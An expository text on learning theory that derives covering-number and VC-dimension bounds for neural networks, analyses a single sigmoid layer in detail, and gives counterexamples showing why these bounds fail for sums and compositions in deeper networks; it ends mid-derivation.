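# Covering numbers and VC dimension of deep networks: bounding complexity layer by layer

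## Covering numbers, VC dimension and the generalisation bounds they give

A feedforward neural network is a function built from units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by adjustable weights, adds an adjustable constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. Common choices are the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1+e^(−t)), and the ReLU, max(0, t). The architecture consists of the wiring, the number of layers L and the number of units U. Once it is fixed, the network has W free parameters, its weights and biases, and each setting of them gives one function. The network's function class F is the set of functions given by all allowed parameter settings. Covering numbers and the VC dimension measure how rich this set is. They are used mainly in generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between a network's error on its training examples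 and its error on new ones.

In the standard setting, the m training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) and any new examples come independently from the same unknown probability distribution. Telgarsky (2021) concedes in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* that real data do not satisfy this assumption, but much of the analysis carries over to more practical settings. We assume that all labels and network outputs lie between 0 and 1. The training error of a network f, written êr(f), is the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the training examples, and the expected error er(f) is the mean of (f(x) − y)² for a new example. For a classifier, where labels and outputs are 0 or 1, these are the fraction of training examples f gets wrong and the probability that it gets a new one wrong.

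Suppose the two errors differ by at most ε for every f in F at once. Let f̂ be the function with the lowest training error and f₀ the one with the lowest expected error. Then

er(f̂) ≤ êr(f̂) + ε ≤ êr(f₀) + ε ≤ er(f₀) + 2ε,

so minimising the training error comes within 2ε of the best the class can do. How good that best is, is a separate matter. Bachoc (2025), in *Selected theoretical aspects of machine learning and deep learning*, calls the shortfall of f₀ against the ideal predictor the approximation error. It shrinks as F grows, while the gap between training and expected error widens.

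### From a finite class to a finite cover

Fix one function f before looking at the data. Its training error is then an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean er(f), and Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( |êr(f) − er(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²m).

The inequality does not apply directly to f̂, because training chooses f̂ by looking at the same data. A search through many functions tends to turn up one whose training error is low by luck. The way round this is to bound the chance that any function in the class deviates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so for a class of N functions

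P( some f in F has a gap above ε ) ≤ 2N exp(−2ε²m).

The right-hand side is at most δ once m ≥ (1/(2ε²))·(ln N + ln(2/δ)). This sample size depends on N only through ln N, so the class can be very large. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, apply the argument to networks that store each parameter in k bits. Such a network computes at most 2^(kW) functions, and the sufficient sample size grows in proportion to kW. In this sense, every network on a digital computer has a finite class. The count is crude because moving from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters doubles ln N, even though most of the added functions are nearly identical to functions already in the class.

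A cover counts near-copies once. Measure the distance between f and g in the sup norm, the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs, and let N(ε) be the smallest number of functions such that every member of F lies within ε of one of them. Since all the values lie in [0, 1],

|(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²| = |f(x) − g(x)| · |f(x) + g(x) − 2y| ≤ 2|f(x) − g(x)|.

Replacing f by a member of the cover within ε/8 of it therefore moves the training error by at most ε/4 and the expected error by at most ε/4. If f has a gap above ε, its stand-in has a gap above ε/2. There are only N(ε/8) stand-ins, and they do not depend on the sample, so the finite-class bound applies to them:

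P( some f in F has a gap above ε ) ≤ 2N(ε/8) exp(−ε²m/2).

A sample of size m ≥ (2/ε²)·(ln N(ε/8) + ln(2/δ)) is enough. The only property of the squared loss that this argument uses is that a small change in the prediction makes a small change in the loss, so the argument works equally well for other losses with that property.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ln N(0.0125) = 1000, the formula gives 200 × (1000 + 5.3), or about 201,000 examples. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds fewer than 2,000 examples, while doubling ln N adds 200,000. Nearly all of the required examples here are due to the size of the cover, which is why work on networks concentrates on bounding ln N(ε).

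*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses the same step, a union bound over a finite sup-norm cover, to control the error of ReLU networks, but with Bernstein's inequality in place of Hoeffding's. Bernstein's inequality accounts for variance, so it gives a better rate when functions close to the best one also have losses that vary little from the best one's.

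### Why the metric matters

Closeness in the sup norm is a strict requirement, and even a simple class of functions can have no finite cover under it. One example is the class of step functions on [0, 1], which equal 0 below some threshold and 1 from the threshold onwards. Two step functions with thresholds a < b differ by 1 at every x in [a, b), so their sup distance is 1 however close a and b are. A single function within ε of both would put them within 2ε of each other, which is impossible when ε < 1/2. At any scale below 1/2, each member of a cover can therefore cover only one step function, and since there are infinitely many step functions, no finite cover exists.

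If we measure distance by the average gap over inputs spread evenly on [0, 1], steps with thresholds a < b are b − a apart. About 1/(2ε) steps, with thresholds ε, 3ε, 5ε and so on, then cover the whole class to within ε.

A similar bound holds for the empirical norm, the average gap over the m sample points. The distance between two step functions is then the fraction of sample points that fall between their thresholds. To build a cover, we move the threshold from left to right and add a step function only when it is more than ε away from the last one added. The distances between successive functions in the cover sum to at most 1, so the cover contains at most 1/ε + 1 functions, regardless of the number or position of the sample points.

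Even a single sigmoid unit has no finite sup-norm cover at any scale below 1/2 if its weights can be arbitrarily large. The unit 1/(1+e^(−k(x−a))) approaches the step at a as the weight k grows, so for any finite set of distinct thresholds, a large enough k puts the units at sup distance almost 1 from one another. Sup-norm covers of sigmoid networks therefore need a limit on the weights, but covers in an average norm may not.

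The empirical norm has its own price. A cover in this norm depends on the sample, whereas the Hoeffding step needed functions chosen beforehand. Anthony and Bartlett's proof, whose techniques go back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, gets round this with an imaginary second sample of m examples:

1. If some f has a training error far from its expected error, then with probability at least 1/2 its errors on the two samples also lie far apart. The unknown expected error drops out of the problem.
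2. The 2m examples are independent and have the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one sample with the i-th example of the other, by a coin toss for each i, changes no probabilities.
3. Hold the 2m points fixed and let only the coin tosses vary. A cover of F on those points is now a fixed finite set, and Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to it.

The result is

P( some f in F has a gap above ε ) ≤ 4 N₁(ε/16, 2m) exp(−ε²m/32).

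Here N₁(ε, m) is the uniform covering number, the largest covering number at scale ε in the empirical norm over all samples of size m. Some papers, such as *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025), use the root-mean-square gap instead. The average gap never exceeds the root-mean-square gap, which never exceeds the largest gap, so the covering numbers increase in the same order.

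### Counting labelings

For classifiers with outputs 0 and 1, a simpler measure of complexity is the growth function Π(m), the largest number of distinct labelings the class gives to any m points. It is at most 2^m. The growth function is also a covering number. If the distance between two classifiers is the largest difference between their outputs on the sample points, then different labelings are at distance 1, and a cover at any scale below 1/2 must have a separate member for each labeling. For the step functions, Bachoc derives Π(m) = m + 1, since every labeling of points in increasing order is a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s.

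A class shatters a set of m points if its functions give them all 2^m labelings, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Step functions have VC dimension 1, because no step labels the smaller of two points 1 and the larger one 0. Lines in the plane shatter any three non-collinear points. More generally, linear classifiers with a bias on d inputs have VC dimension d + 1, equal to their number of parameters. The class of all functions from [0, 1] to {0, 1} has infinite VC dimension.

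The two-sample argument, with labelings in place of a cover, gives Anthony and Bartlett the bound

P( some f in F has a gap above ε ) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−ε²m/8).

If the class shatters sets of every size, then Π(2m) = 4^m, the right-hand side is always above 1, and the bound says nothing. It becomes useful when Π grows more slowly than exponentially. Sauer's lemma guarantees this for any class of finite VC dimension V:

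Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, V) ≤ (em/V)^V for m ≥ V,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. With V = 10 and m = 1000, the number of labelings is at most about 2 × 10²⁴, out of a conceivable 10³⁰¹.

The proof is by induction on m. We take m points with the largest number of labelings and set the last point aside. The number of labelings of all m points is A + B, where A is the number of labelings of the first m − 1 points and B is the number of those that occur with both a 0 and a 1 at the last point. The induction hypothesis bounds A by the sum of C(m − 1, i) from i = 0 to V. The labelings counted by B cannot shatter a set of V points, because adding the last point would give a shattered set of V + 1 points. So B is at most the same sum up to i = V − 1. By Pascal's rule, C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1) = C(m, i), the two sums add up to the sum in the lemma.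 Sauer, Shelah, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis, among others, found the result independently around 1971 and 1972.

Putting the lemma into the bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier with the lowest training error has an expected error within

√( (32/m)·(V ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ)) )

of the best in the class. Anthony and Bartlett also prove a matching limit: no learning algorithm can manage with a significantly smaller sample if it has to succeed for every distribution. That tightness is a statement about the worst distribution, and a particular problem may need far fewer examples.

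### From pseudo-dimension to a cover

The pseudo-dimension extends shattering to real-valued functions, which networks usually compute. It is the largest number of points x₁, …, x_V that have levels r₁, …, r_V such that functions in the class pass above and below the levels in all 2^V combinations. Equivalently, it is the VC dimension of the regions below the graphs of the functions. Applying a fixed non-decreasing function, such as a sigmoid, to the output cannot increase the pseudo-dimension. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, state that for a network with a fixed architecture and fixed activation functions, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension of the classifier given by the sign of the output, so a bound on one is also a bound on the other.

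A finite pseudo-dimension V gives a small cover. In the form due to Haussler,

N₁(ε, m) ≤ e(V + 1)(2e/ε)^V.

This bound does not depend on the sample size m. A slightly weaker bound, with an extra factor ln(2e/ε) inside the power, has a short proof. Choose a largest possible set of functions in which any two are at average distance greater than ε, and let M be its size. This set is a cover, because any function further than ε from all its members could be added to it.

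If we draw an input x at random and a level r uniformly from [0, 1], the level falls between g(x) and h(x) with probability |g(x) − h(x)|. A random pair (x, r) therefore separates two given functions on the list with probability greater than ε, and k independent draws all fail to separate them with probability at most e^(−εk). With k about (1/ε) ln(2M), on average at least half of the M functions have an above-or-below pattern that no other function on the list shares. By Sauer's lemma, applied to the regions below the graphs, there are at most (ek/V)^V patterns, so M/2 ≤ (ek/V)^V. Since k depends on M only through its logarithm, solving for M shows that it is at most (1/ε)^V, up to logarithmic factors.

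The step functions have V = 1, so Haussler's bound is 4e²/ε, or about 30/ε. The true number is about 1/ε, so the bound has the right power of ε but a constant about 30 times too large. If distance is instead the largest gap over the sample, covering the same class takes m + 1 functions.

Together with the uniform bound of the two-sample argument, Haussler's cover gives a sufficient sample size of

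m ≥ (32/ε²)·( V ln(32e/ε) + ln(4e(V + 1)/δ) ).

### Counting parameters or measuring weights

These bounds depend on the network only through its VC dimension V, which depends on the architecture. They allow the parameters to be any real numbers, but V grows with the number of parameters. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) gives an early example for networks of units that output 0 or 1 according to the sign of a weighted sum. If a network with W weights and U units misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of its training examples, a sample size of order (W/ε) log(U/ε) is sufficient for it to misclassify at most a fraction ε of new ones. The factor is 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because the network fits nearly all of its training data, and small error rates are easier to estimate accurately.

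The alternative is to limit the size of the weights rather than their number. The pseudo-dimension doesn't help here because it counts a pattern as achieved however narrowly the functions clear the levels. For example, functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose total movement up and down is at most B can achieve every pattern on any number of points by making tiny oscillations, so their pseudo-dimension is infinite. Anthony and Bartlett show that if these functions must clear each level by at least γ, the largest number of points on which they can achieve every pattern is exactly 1 + ⌊B/(2γ)⌋. This number, which depends on the scale γ, is called the fat-shattering dimension, and it also bounds covering numbers. Limiting the weights similarly prevents a network from making many large swings, however many hidden units it has.

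Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...*, obtained such a bound for L layers of sigmoid units in which the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most A. The probability of misclassifying a new example exceeds an error estimate, closely related to the squared error on the training set, by a term of order

(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √((ln d)/m),

up to logarithmic factors, where c is a constant and d the input dimension. W does not appear. Depth does, in an exponent that is 3 for two layers and 15 for five, so unless cA is small the bound deteriorates quickly as layers are added.

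Bounds based on parameter counts and bounds based on weight norms can rank networks differently. Telgarsky points out that the norms of the weights can vary while the architecture and its VC dimension stay fixed, and that generalisation varies with the norms. Of these, only the weight-based bounds can reflect this variation, provided that training finds small weights. Bounds based on parameter counts are also often vacuous for networks with more parameters than training examples, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

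## Bounding the complexity of a single sigmoid layer

To apply these results to a network, we need its covering number. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of n units,

f(x) = c₀ + c₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + cₙσ(wₙ·x + θₙ),

where x is a vector of d inputs. Unit i has inner weights wᵢ, a bias θᵢ and an output weight cᵢ. The activation σ can be any nondecreasing function with values in [0, 1], so both the logistic sigmoid and the step function qualify. Anthony and Bartlett call this a two-layer network, because they count the output as a layer.

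With enough units, such networks come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, so the covering number must grow with the number of units, n. Hamers and Kohler (2006), in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the L2 error of neural network regression estimates*, trace the approximation result to three independent papers of 1989. To find out how fast the covering number grows, we first cover a single unit and then combine the covers of n units. The method for one unit comes from work by Dudley, Pollard and Haussler. Györfi, Kohler and colleagues (2002), in *A distribution-free theory of nonparametric regression*, use it to bound the whole layer.

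### One unit

Before the activation, a unit computes the affine function w·x + θ. The region below its graph is the set of points (x, t) with w·x + θ − t ≥ 0. The functions w·x + θ + αt, with arbitrary real coefficients, form a vector space of dimension d + 2, with one dimension for each of the d weights, one for θ and one for α. The following lemma therefore bounds the VC dimension of the regions by d + 2.

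*If G is a vector space of functions of dimension r, the sets {z : g(z) ≥ 0} with g in G shatter no set of r + 1 points.*

To prove it, take any points z₁, …, z_(r+1). As g runs through G, the vectors (g(z₁), …, g(z_(r+1))) fill a subspace of dimension at most r. Some nonzero vector a is orthogonal to this subspace, so

a₁g(z₁) + … + a_(r+1)g(z_(r+1)) = 0 for every g in G.

We can assume that at least one aᵢ is negative, since otherwise we can replace a by −a. If the sets shattered the points, some g would be negative at exactly those points where aᵢ is negative. Then no term of the sum would be negative and at least one would be positive, so the sum could not be 0.

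The pseudo-dimension of affine functions is exactly d + 1, so d + 2 is one too high. Proving this takes a slightly longer argument, which uses the fact that α is always −1 in the regions we need. We keep d + 2 because the difference affects only the constants below.

Applying a fixed nondecreasing activation function h to every function in a class F cannot raise the pseudo-dimension. Suppose the functions h(f(x)), with f in F, achieve all 2^V above-or-below patterns at points x₁, …, x_V with levels r₁, …, r_V. Choose one f for each pattern. At each point xᵢ, let uᵢ be the smallest value of f(xᵢ) among the patterns that require "above", and lᵢ the largest among those that require "below". Then h(uᵢ) > rᵢ ≥ h(lᵢ), and since h is nondecreasing, uᵢ > lᵢ. The chosen functions f therefore achieve the same patterns with the midpoint of lᵢ and uᵢ as the level at xᵢ, so the pseudo-dimension of F is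 at least V. The function h need not be continuous.

One unit therefore has pseudo-dimension at most d + 2, and Haussler's bound gives the class of all single units the covering number

N₁(ε, m) ≤ e(d + 3)(2e/ε)^(d+2).

This bound is polynomial in 1/ε and does not depend on the size of w or θ. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ln N₁ is at most 51.5.

Rounding the parameters to a grid builds a cover more directly, but the size of the cover then depends on the size of the weights. Suppose the inputs lie in [0, 1], σ is the logistic sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, and no parameter exceeds B in absolute value. Moving each of the d + 1 parameters by at most 4ε/(d + 1) changes the output by at most ε, so about B(d + 1)/(4ε) values per parameter are enough. In the same example, ln N is about 36 for B = 1 and 112 for B = 1000. The grid cover is smaller than the pseudo-dimension bound when B is below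 about 4. It is also a cover in the sup norm, which the pseudo-dimension bound does not provide.

We have already seen that no sup-norm bound can hold for all w and θ. Lin (2018), in *Generalization and Expressivity for Deep Nets*, nevertheless states the bound for one class in the sup norm, arguing that a sup-norm covering number is at most the average-norm one, when it is in fact at least the average-norm one.

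### Adding and multiplying covers

Two rules turn covers of single units into a cover of the layer. Lin proves both for the sup norm, and the same proofs work for the average over a sample.

The sum rule concerns the functions f + g with f in F and g in G:

N(ε + ν, F + G) ≤ N(ε, F) · N(ν, G).

Given a cover of F at scale ε and a cover of G at scale ν, each f in F is within ε of some f* in the first cover, and each g in G is within ν of some g* in the second. By the triangle inequality, f* + g* is within ε + ν of f + g. The number of sums f* + g* is at most the product of the sizes of the two covers.

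For products, suppose that |f| ≤ M₁ throughout F and |g| ≤ M₂ throughout G. Then

N(ε + ν, F · G) ≤ N(ε/M₂, F) · N(ν/M₁, G).

The proof splits the error into two parts:

fg − f*g* = f(g − g*) + g*(f − f*).

The first part is at most M₁ · ν/M₁ = ν on average, and the second at most M₂ · ε/M₂ = ε. The second bound requires |g*| ≤ M₂, which may not hold for a member of a cover. We can ensure it by clipping the values of g* to [−M₂, M₂], which cannot move g* further from any function in G.

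### The whole layer

Let every output weight, including c₀, be at most Γ in absolute value. The network is a sum of n + 1 terms, and by the sum rule we can allow each of them an error of ε/(n + 1). For the term cᵢσ(wᵢ·x + θᵢ), we use the product rule and give half of the allowance to each factor:

- The output weight lies in [−Γ, Γ]. Covering this interval at scale ε/(2(n + 1)) takes at most 4Γ(n + 1)/ε numbers.
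- The unit needs a cover at scale ε/(2Γ(n + 1)), which has at most e(d + 3)(4eΓ(n + 1)/ε)^(d+2) members.

The constant c₀ needs at most 2Γ(n + 1)/ε numbers. Multiplying everything together gives

N₁(ε, m) ≤ (d + 3)ⁿ · (4eΓ(n + 1)/ε)^(n(d+3)+1),

so ln N₁ is of order nd · ln(nΓ/ε). The number of units and the number of inputs enter as factors, while Γ and 1/ε appear only inside the logarithm. Lin prints nᵈ in place of n in the corresponding formula, although the class it describes has n units.

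With the exact pseudo-dimension d + 1 instead of d + 2, the exponent becomes n(d + 2) + 1. This is the number of parameters W, since each of the n units has d inner weights, a bias and an output weight, and c₀ adds one more.

Hamers and Kohler give the bound in the form

N₁(ε, m) ≤ (6eΓ(n + 1)/ε)^((2d+5)n+1),

for networks whose absolute output weights sum to at most Γ, and credit it to Györfi and colleagues. The coefficient 2d + 5 is 2(d + 2) + 1. The doubling arises because their proof starts from the weaker bound for one class, with the extra logarithm inside the power, and absorbs that logarithm by doubling the exponent.

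Take d = 10, n = 100, Γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, which gives a network with 1,201 parameters. The bound of Györfi and colleagues is ln N₁ ≤ 24,300, and the version derived above gives 12,400. If the absolute output weights sum to at most Γ, the errors of the units enter the output with total weight at most Γ, so it is enough to cover each unit at scale ε/(2Γ), without the factor n + 1. Rounding each output weight to within ε/(2(n + 1)) then keeps the total error at most ε. This lowers the bound on ln N₁ to about 6,750.

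The two-sample bound of the previous section uses a cover at scale ε/16. For ε = 0.1, the derived bound gives ln N₁ ≤ 16,000 at that scale. With δ = 0.01 and outputs clipped to [0, 1], about 51 million examples are then sufficient, which is more than 40,000 per parameter.

Hamers and Kohler studied a problem in which a direct calculation shows how loose such figures can be. They assume that the input takes only K distinct values and that the labels lie between −M and M, where M is at least 1. The method they analyse finds the network with K − 1 hidden units and output weights of at most 2M that has the smallest squared error on the training set, and clips its output to [−M, M]. Using the covering bound, they show that its expected squared distance from the true regression function, the mean label for each input, is at most

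101M²(2d + 5) · ln(48eM²m³) · K/m.

Hamers and Kohler can also bound the error without covers, by (4/e + 2)M² · K/m, because the network has enough units to fit each of the K input values separately. With d = 10, M = 1 and a million examples, the factor in front of K/m is about 117,000 in the covering bound and 3.5 in this one. Both bounds shrink like K/m, apart from the logarithm, but the covering argument makes the constant more than 30,000 times larger than necessary. Hamers and Kohler attribute the large constants to how hard the worst-case analysis is, especially bounding the covering numbers of networks, and expect the method to do better in practice.

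The covering bound is more useful when the regression function is a sum of functions of the separate inputs. If input j takes Kⱼ values, a network with K₁ + … + K_d − d hidden units can represent such a function as closely as required, and K₁ + … + K_d replaces K in the error bound. With 20 inputs that each take two values, K can be as large as 2²⁰, or about a million, while the sum is only 40. The smaller network cannot fit each combination of input values separately, so the direct calculation does not apply. Because ln N₁ has a factor of n, the number of hidden units, a network with fewer units has a proportionally smaller bound.

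Researchers are still sharpening bounds on covering numbers, partly because logarithmic factors in these bounds carry over to error rates. For deep ReLU networks, *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) uses sharper bounds to remove a factor of (log m)⁶ from the best known rate for estimating Lipschitz functions.

### Which assumptions the bound needs

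The proof uses monotonicity only in the step from affine functions to units, but some condition on σ is necessary there. With σ(t) = sin t and a single input, the frequency w can be chosen so that the outputs sin(wx₁), …, sin(wxₘ) come arbitrarily close to any m numbers in [−1, 1], if no xᵢ is a combination of the others with rational coefficients. The covering number then grows exponentially with m, even though the unit has only one parameter.

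The activation function need not be monotone. In *Radial Basis Function Networks and Complexity Regularization in Function Learning*, Krzyżak and Linder (1998) allow any activation function of bounded variation, meaning that its total movement up and down is finite, for units that respond to the distance between the input and a centre. For sigmoid-type units, the same extension follows from the sum rule. A function of bounded variation is the difference of two bounded nondecreasing functions, so a unit with such an activation is the difference of two units that we can already cover. This argument does not apply to the sine, which has infinite total variation because it oscillates forever.

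The output weights have to be bounded because if c₀ can be any real number, the class contains constants arbitrarily far apart, and no finite set of functions covers them all. Clipping the network's output to [0, 1] removes this obstacle, but the proof still fails because two units with large output weights of opposite sign can magnify a tiny difference between their outputs. The complexity then depends on finer details of the shape of σ than whether it is monotone.

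The bounded range of σ matters too. The ReLU is nondecreasing, so the monotone rule applies to it, but its values have no upper limit. Multiplying the inner weights and bias of a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, so a limit on the output weights alone does not restrict which functions the network can compute.

For sigmoid units, by contrast, the inner weights and biases can be arbitrary real numbers. Hamers and Kohler need this freedom because their network fits K input values by projecting them onto a line and placing a near-step between each pair of neighbours. The closer two neighbours lie on the line, the larger the inner weights must be.

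The activation σ does not have to be smooth. The bound is the same for step units as for logistic units, even though a step function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Lin's proof for two hidden layers reuses the sum and product rules but requires a Lipschitz activation in the second layer.

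## Why the single-layer bound does not extend to deeper networks

In a network with two hidden layers, a unit in the second layer computes σ(u(x)), where

u(x) = b + a₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + θₙ).

The bound for a first-layer unit started from the small pseudo-dimension of affine functions, which form a finite-dimensional vector space, and then applied the monotone rule and Haussler's bound. Those last two steps work for any class of inputs to σ with finite pseudo-dimension, but the vector-space argument does not work for the functions u. With fixed inner weights wᵢ and biases θᵢ, these functions form a vector space of dimension at most n + 1. But these parameters also vary, and no finite-dimensional space contains the functions u for all their values. For example, any finite number of step units on [0, 1] with different thresholds are linearly independent, because each one jumps at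 a point where the others are constant.

The monotone rule therefore does not help, because we have no bound on the pseudo-dimension of the functions u. The previous section gives a cover of these functions when the weights aᵢ are bounded, but a cover does not bound the pseudo-dimension. Functions of bounded variation, for example, have finite covers but infinite pseudo-dimension. Nor can we get a bound by adding up n classes of finite pseudo-dimension, because pseudo-dimension has no analogue of the sum rule for covering numbers, and the sum of even two such classes can have infinite pseudo-dimension.

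### Sums can have infinite pseudo-dimension

Consider the functions on the integers that equal 1 at finitely many integers and 0 everywhere else. There are countably many of them, so we can list them as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Let F consist of the functions

fₖ = 1 − 2^(−k) + 2^(−k−2)hₖ, k = 1, 2, 3, …

The values of fₖ lie between 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − (3/4)·2^(−k), while fₖ₊₁ is at least 1 − (1/2)·2^(−k) everywhere, so each function in the list lies strictly below the next at every integer. To shatter two points, a class needs one function that is above the level at the first point and below it at the second, and another that does the reverse. Two such functions would cross, and no two functions in F do, so F has pseudo-dimension 1. The constants gₖ = −(1 − 2^(−k)) do not cross either, so their class also has pseudo-dimension 1.

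Among the sums of a function from each class are

fₖ + gₖ = 2^(−k−2)hₖ.

Given any finite set of integers, for each of its subsets some hₖ equals 1 on that subset and 0 elsewhere. Only finitely many values of k occur, so we can choose a level r > 0 below all the heights 2^(−k−2). With r as the level at every point, these sums achieve every above-or-below pattern on the set. The set can be arbitrarily large, so the class of sums has infinite pseudo-dimension.

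Its covering numbers stay small because all the functions fₖ with k ≥ K lie within 2^(−K) of f_K in the sup norm. About log₂(1/ε) functions therefore cover F, and the same number cover the constants. At ε = 0.01, the sum rule covers all the sums with 8 × 8 = 64 functions. As k grows, the heights 2^(−k−2) soon become too small to affect the cover, but a pattern counts toward the pseudo-dimension however small the heights are.

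Two classes can each have finite pseudo-dimension while their sums have infinite pseudo-dimension, which is easy to overlook. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, contains a lemma that bounds the pseudo-dimension of a class of sums by 32(d₁ log d₁ + d₂ log d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the pseudo-dimensions of the two classes and are at least 6. The bound fails if we add 1 to the constants above and put finitely many further functions into each class, because the classes then meet the lemma's conditions but their sums still have infinite pseudo-dimension. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) quotes a similar bound for sums of k classes and credits it to *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2021). But the theorem in that paper bounds the fat-shattering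 dimension, at every scale, of classes formed by taking the maximum or the mean of k functions.

For the maximum, a bound on the pseudo-dimension has a short proof. The maximum of f and g lies above a level exactly when f or g does, so the patterns of f and g determine the pattern of their maximum. The number of patterns for the maximum is therefore at most the product of the numbers for f and g, which both grow only polynomially with the number of points. This argument fails for the mean, because two functions on opposite sides of a level can have a mean on either side. The example above contradicts the theorem for the mean, since the means of fₖ and gₖ shatter arbitrarily large sets at small enough scales.

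A second theorem of Attias and Kontorovich is compatible with the example. It concerns functions with values in [−R, R] and any rule for combining k of them whose output changes by at most A times the largest change in its inputs. At scale γ, the fat-shattering dimension of the combined class is at most of order

D · (log(ARk/γ))^(1+δ),

where D is the sum of the fat-shattering dimensions of the k classes at a scale smaller than γ by a constant factor, and δ is a small positive number. The bound is finite at every scale, but the logarithm grows without limit as γ shrinks, which leaves room for an infinite pseudo-dimension.

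### Composing two small classes

We can build a cover of a sum of function classes from covers of the individual classes, so we might try to pass covers directly from one layer to the next without using the pseudo-dimension. Let F be the class of functions computed by the first layer and H the class of functions that the rest of the network applies to its output. The composition H∘F consists of all functions h(f(x)) with f in F and h in H. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, examine when small covers of F and H give a small cover of H∘F.

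They do if the functions in F take values in a finite set. Here F gives only a finite number N₁ of different sequences of values f(x₁), …, f(xₘ) on a sample of m points, and at most mN₁ intermediate values occur in them. Cover H on these values at scale ε, in the largest gap. Any h∘f then has a stand-in: the sequence of f is one of the N₁, and h lies within ε of some member of the cover. This gives

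N(ε, H∘F, m) ≤ N₁ · N(ε, H, mN₁).

We can tighten the bound by covering H separately on each of the N₁ sequences. A sequence contains only m values, so N(ε, H, m) functions are enough for each, and

N(ε, H∘F, m) ≤ N₁ · N(ε, H, m).

The logarithms of the two factors add, so each layer contributes its own term. For a first layer of n step units, Sauer's lemma gives N₁ ≤ (em/(d + 1))^(n(d+1)). With 10 inputs, 100 units and a million examples, ln N₁ is at most about 13,700. The same count fails for logistic units. Anthony and Bartlett point out that even a single sigmoid unit has infinitely many output values. Almost any change in its weights gives a new sequence of outputs, so N₁ is infinite.

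When there are infinitely many intermediate values, composing two simple classes with finite covers can produce a class that has none. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani take F to be the functions wx with w and x in (0, 1), and H to be the single function 1/y. Moving w by ε moves wx by less than ε, so about 1/(2ε) functions cover F, and H needs only one. But the composition 1/(wx) has no finite cover at any scale, even on a single sample point. For a fixed x, every finite list of functions has a largest value at x, and a small enough w makes 1/(wx) exceed it by any amount.

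That example depends on unbounded outputs, which clipping would remove. Replacing 1/y by sin(1/y) shows that bounded outputs are not enough. The composition is then sin(vz), a sine with adjustable frequency v, where v = 1/w and z = 1/x. For suitable sample points, its values come arbitrarily close to any m numbers in [−1, 1], as in the previous section. Both outer functions become arbitrarily steep near 0, so two inputs that the cover of F does not distinguish can have very different outputs.

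Another construction by Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani uses step functions as the outer class. Let F contain all functions f with |f(x) − x| ≤ γ. At scale γ, the identity function alone covers F. Let H contain the step functions, which give only m + 1 labelings to m points. For any m different points in [0, γ] and any labeling of them, some f in F moves every point with label 1 up by γ and every point with label 0 down by γ. The points with label 1 end up at γ or higher and the others at 0 or lower, so the step at γ/2 gives the desired labels. The composition produces all 2^m labelings, so its covering number is at least 2^m at every scale below 1/2 when distance is measured by the largest gap.

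The inner class in this construction has a small cover only at scale γ and above. At finer scales, it needs an exponentially large one. But composition can fail even when the inner class has small covers at every scale. The functions 2^(−k−2)hₖ are an example. A cover at scale ε needs only about log₂(1/ε) of them, however small ε is. Yet a single nondecreasing function, the step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, turns them into the functions hₖ, which produce all 2^m labelings of any m integers. No finite sample therefore guarantees learning from the composed class.

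*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) gives an example of a class with pseudo-dimension at most 2 whose composition with itself has infinite pseudo-dimension. The class contains all constants between 0 and 1 and one fixed function a of two arguments. Substituting the constants for the second argument of a makes the pseudo-dimension infinite. The construction requires real numbers of unlimited precision, so that one constant can determine the behaviour of a at arbitrarily many points. With some activation functions, a single real-valued weight can determine a neural network's behaviour in the same way.

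### Smooth, increasing activations that still fail

The activation function in question can look entirely harmless. Anthony and Bartlett use

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + c·x³·e^(−x²)·sin x

with a small constant c > 0. This function is infinitely differentiable and increases from 0 to 1, and like the logistic sigmoid it is convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right. With c = 0.05, the two functions never differ by more than 0.02. But a network with one input, two hidden units with activation s, and an output unit that takes the sign of a weighted sum has infinite VC dimension.

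To see why, give the hidden units the weights a and −a, and let the output unit compute the sign of s(ax) + s(−ax) − 1. The logistic parts add up to 1 and cancel, which leaves

s(ax) + s(−ax) − 1 = 2c·(ax)³·e^(−a²x²)·sin(ax).

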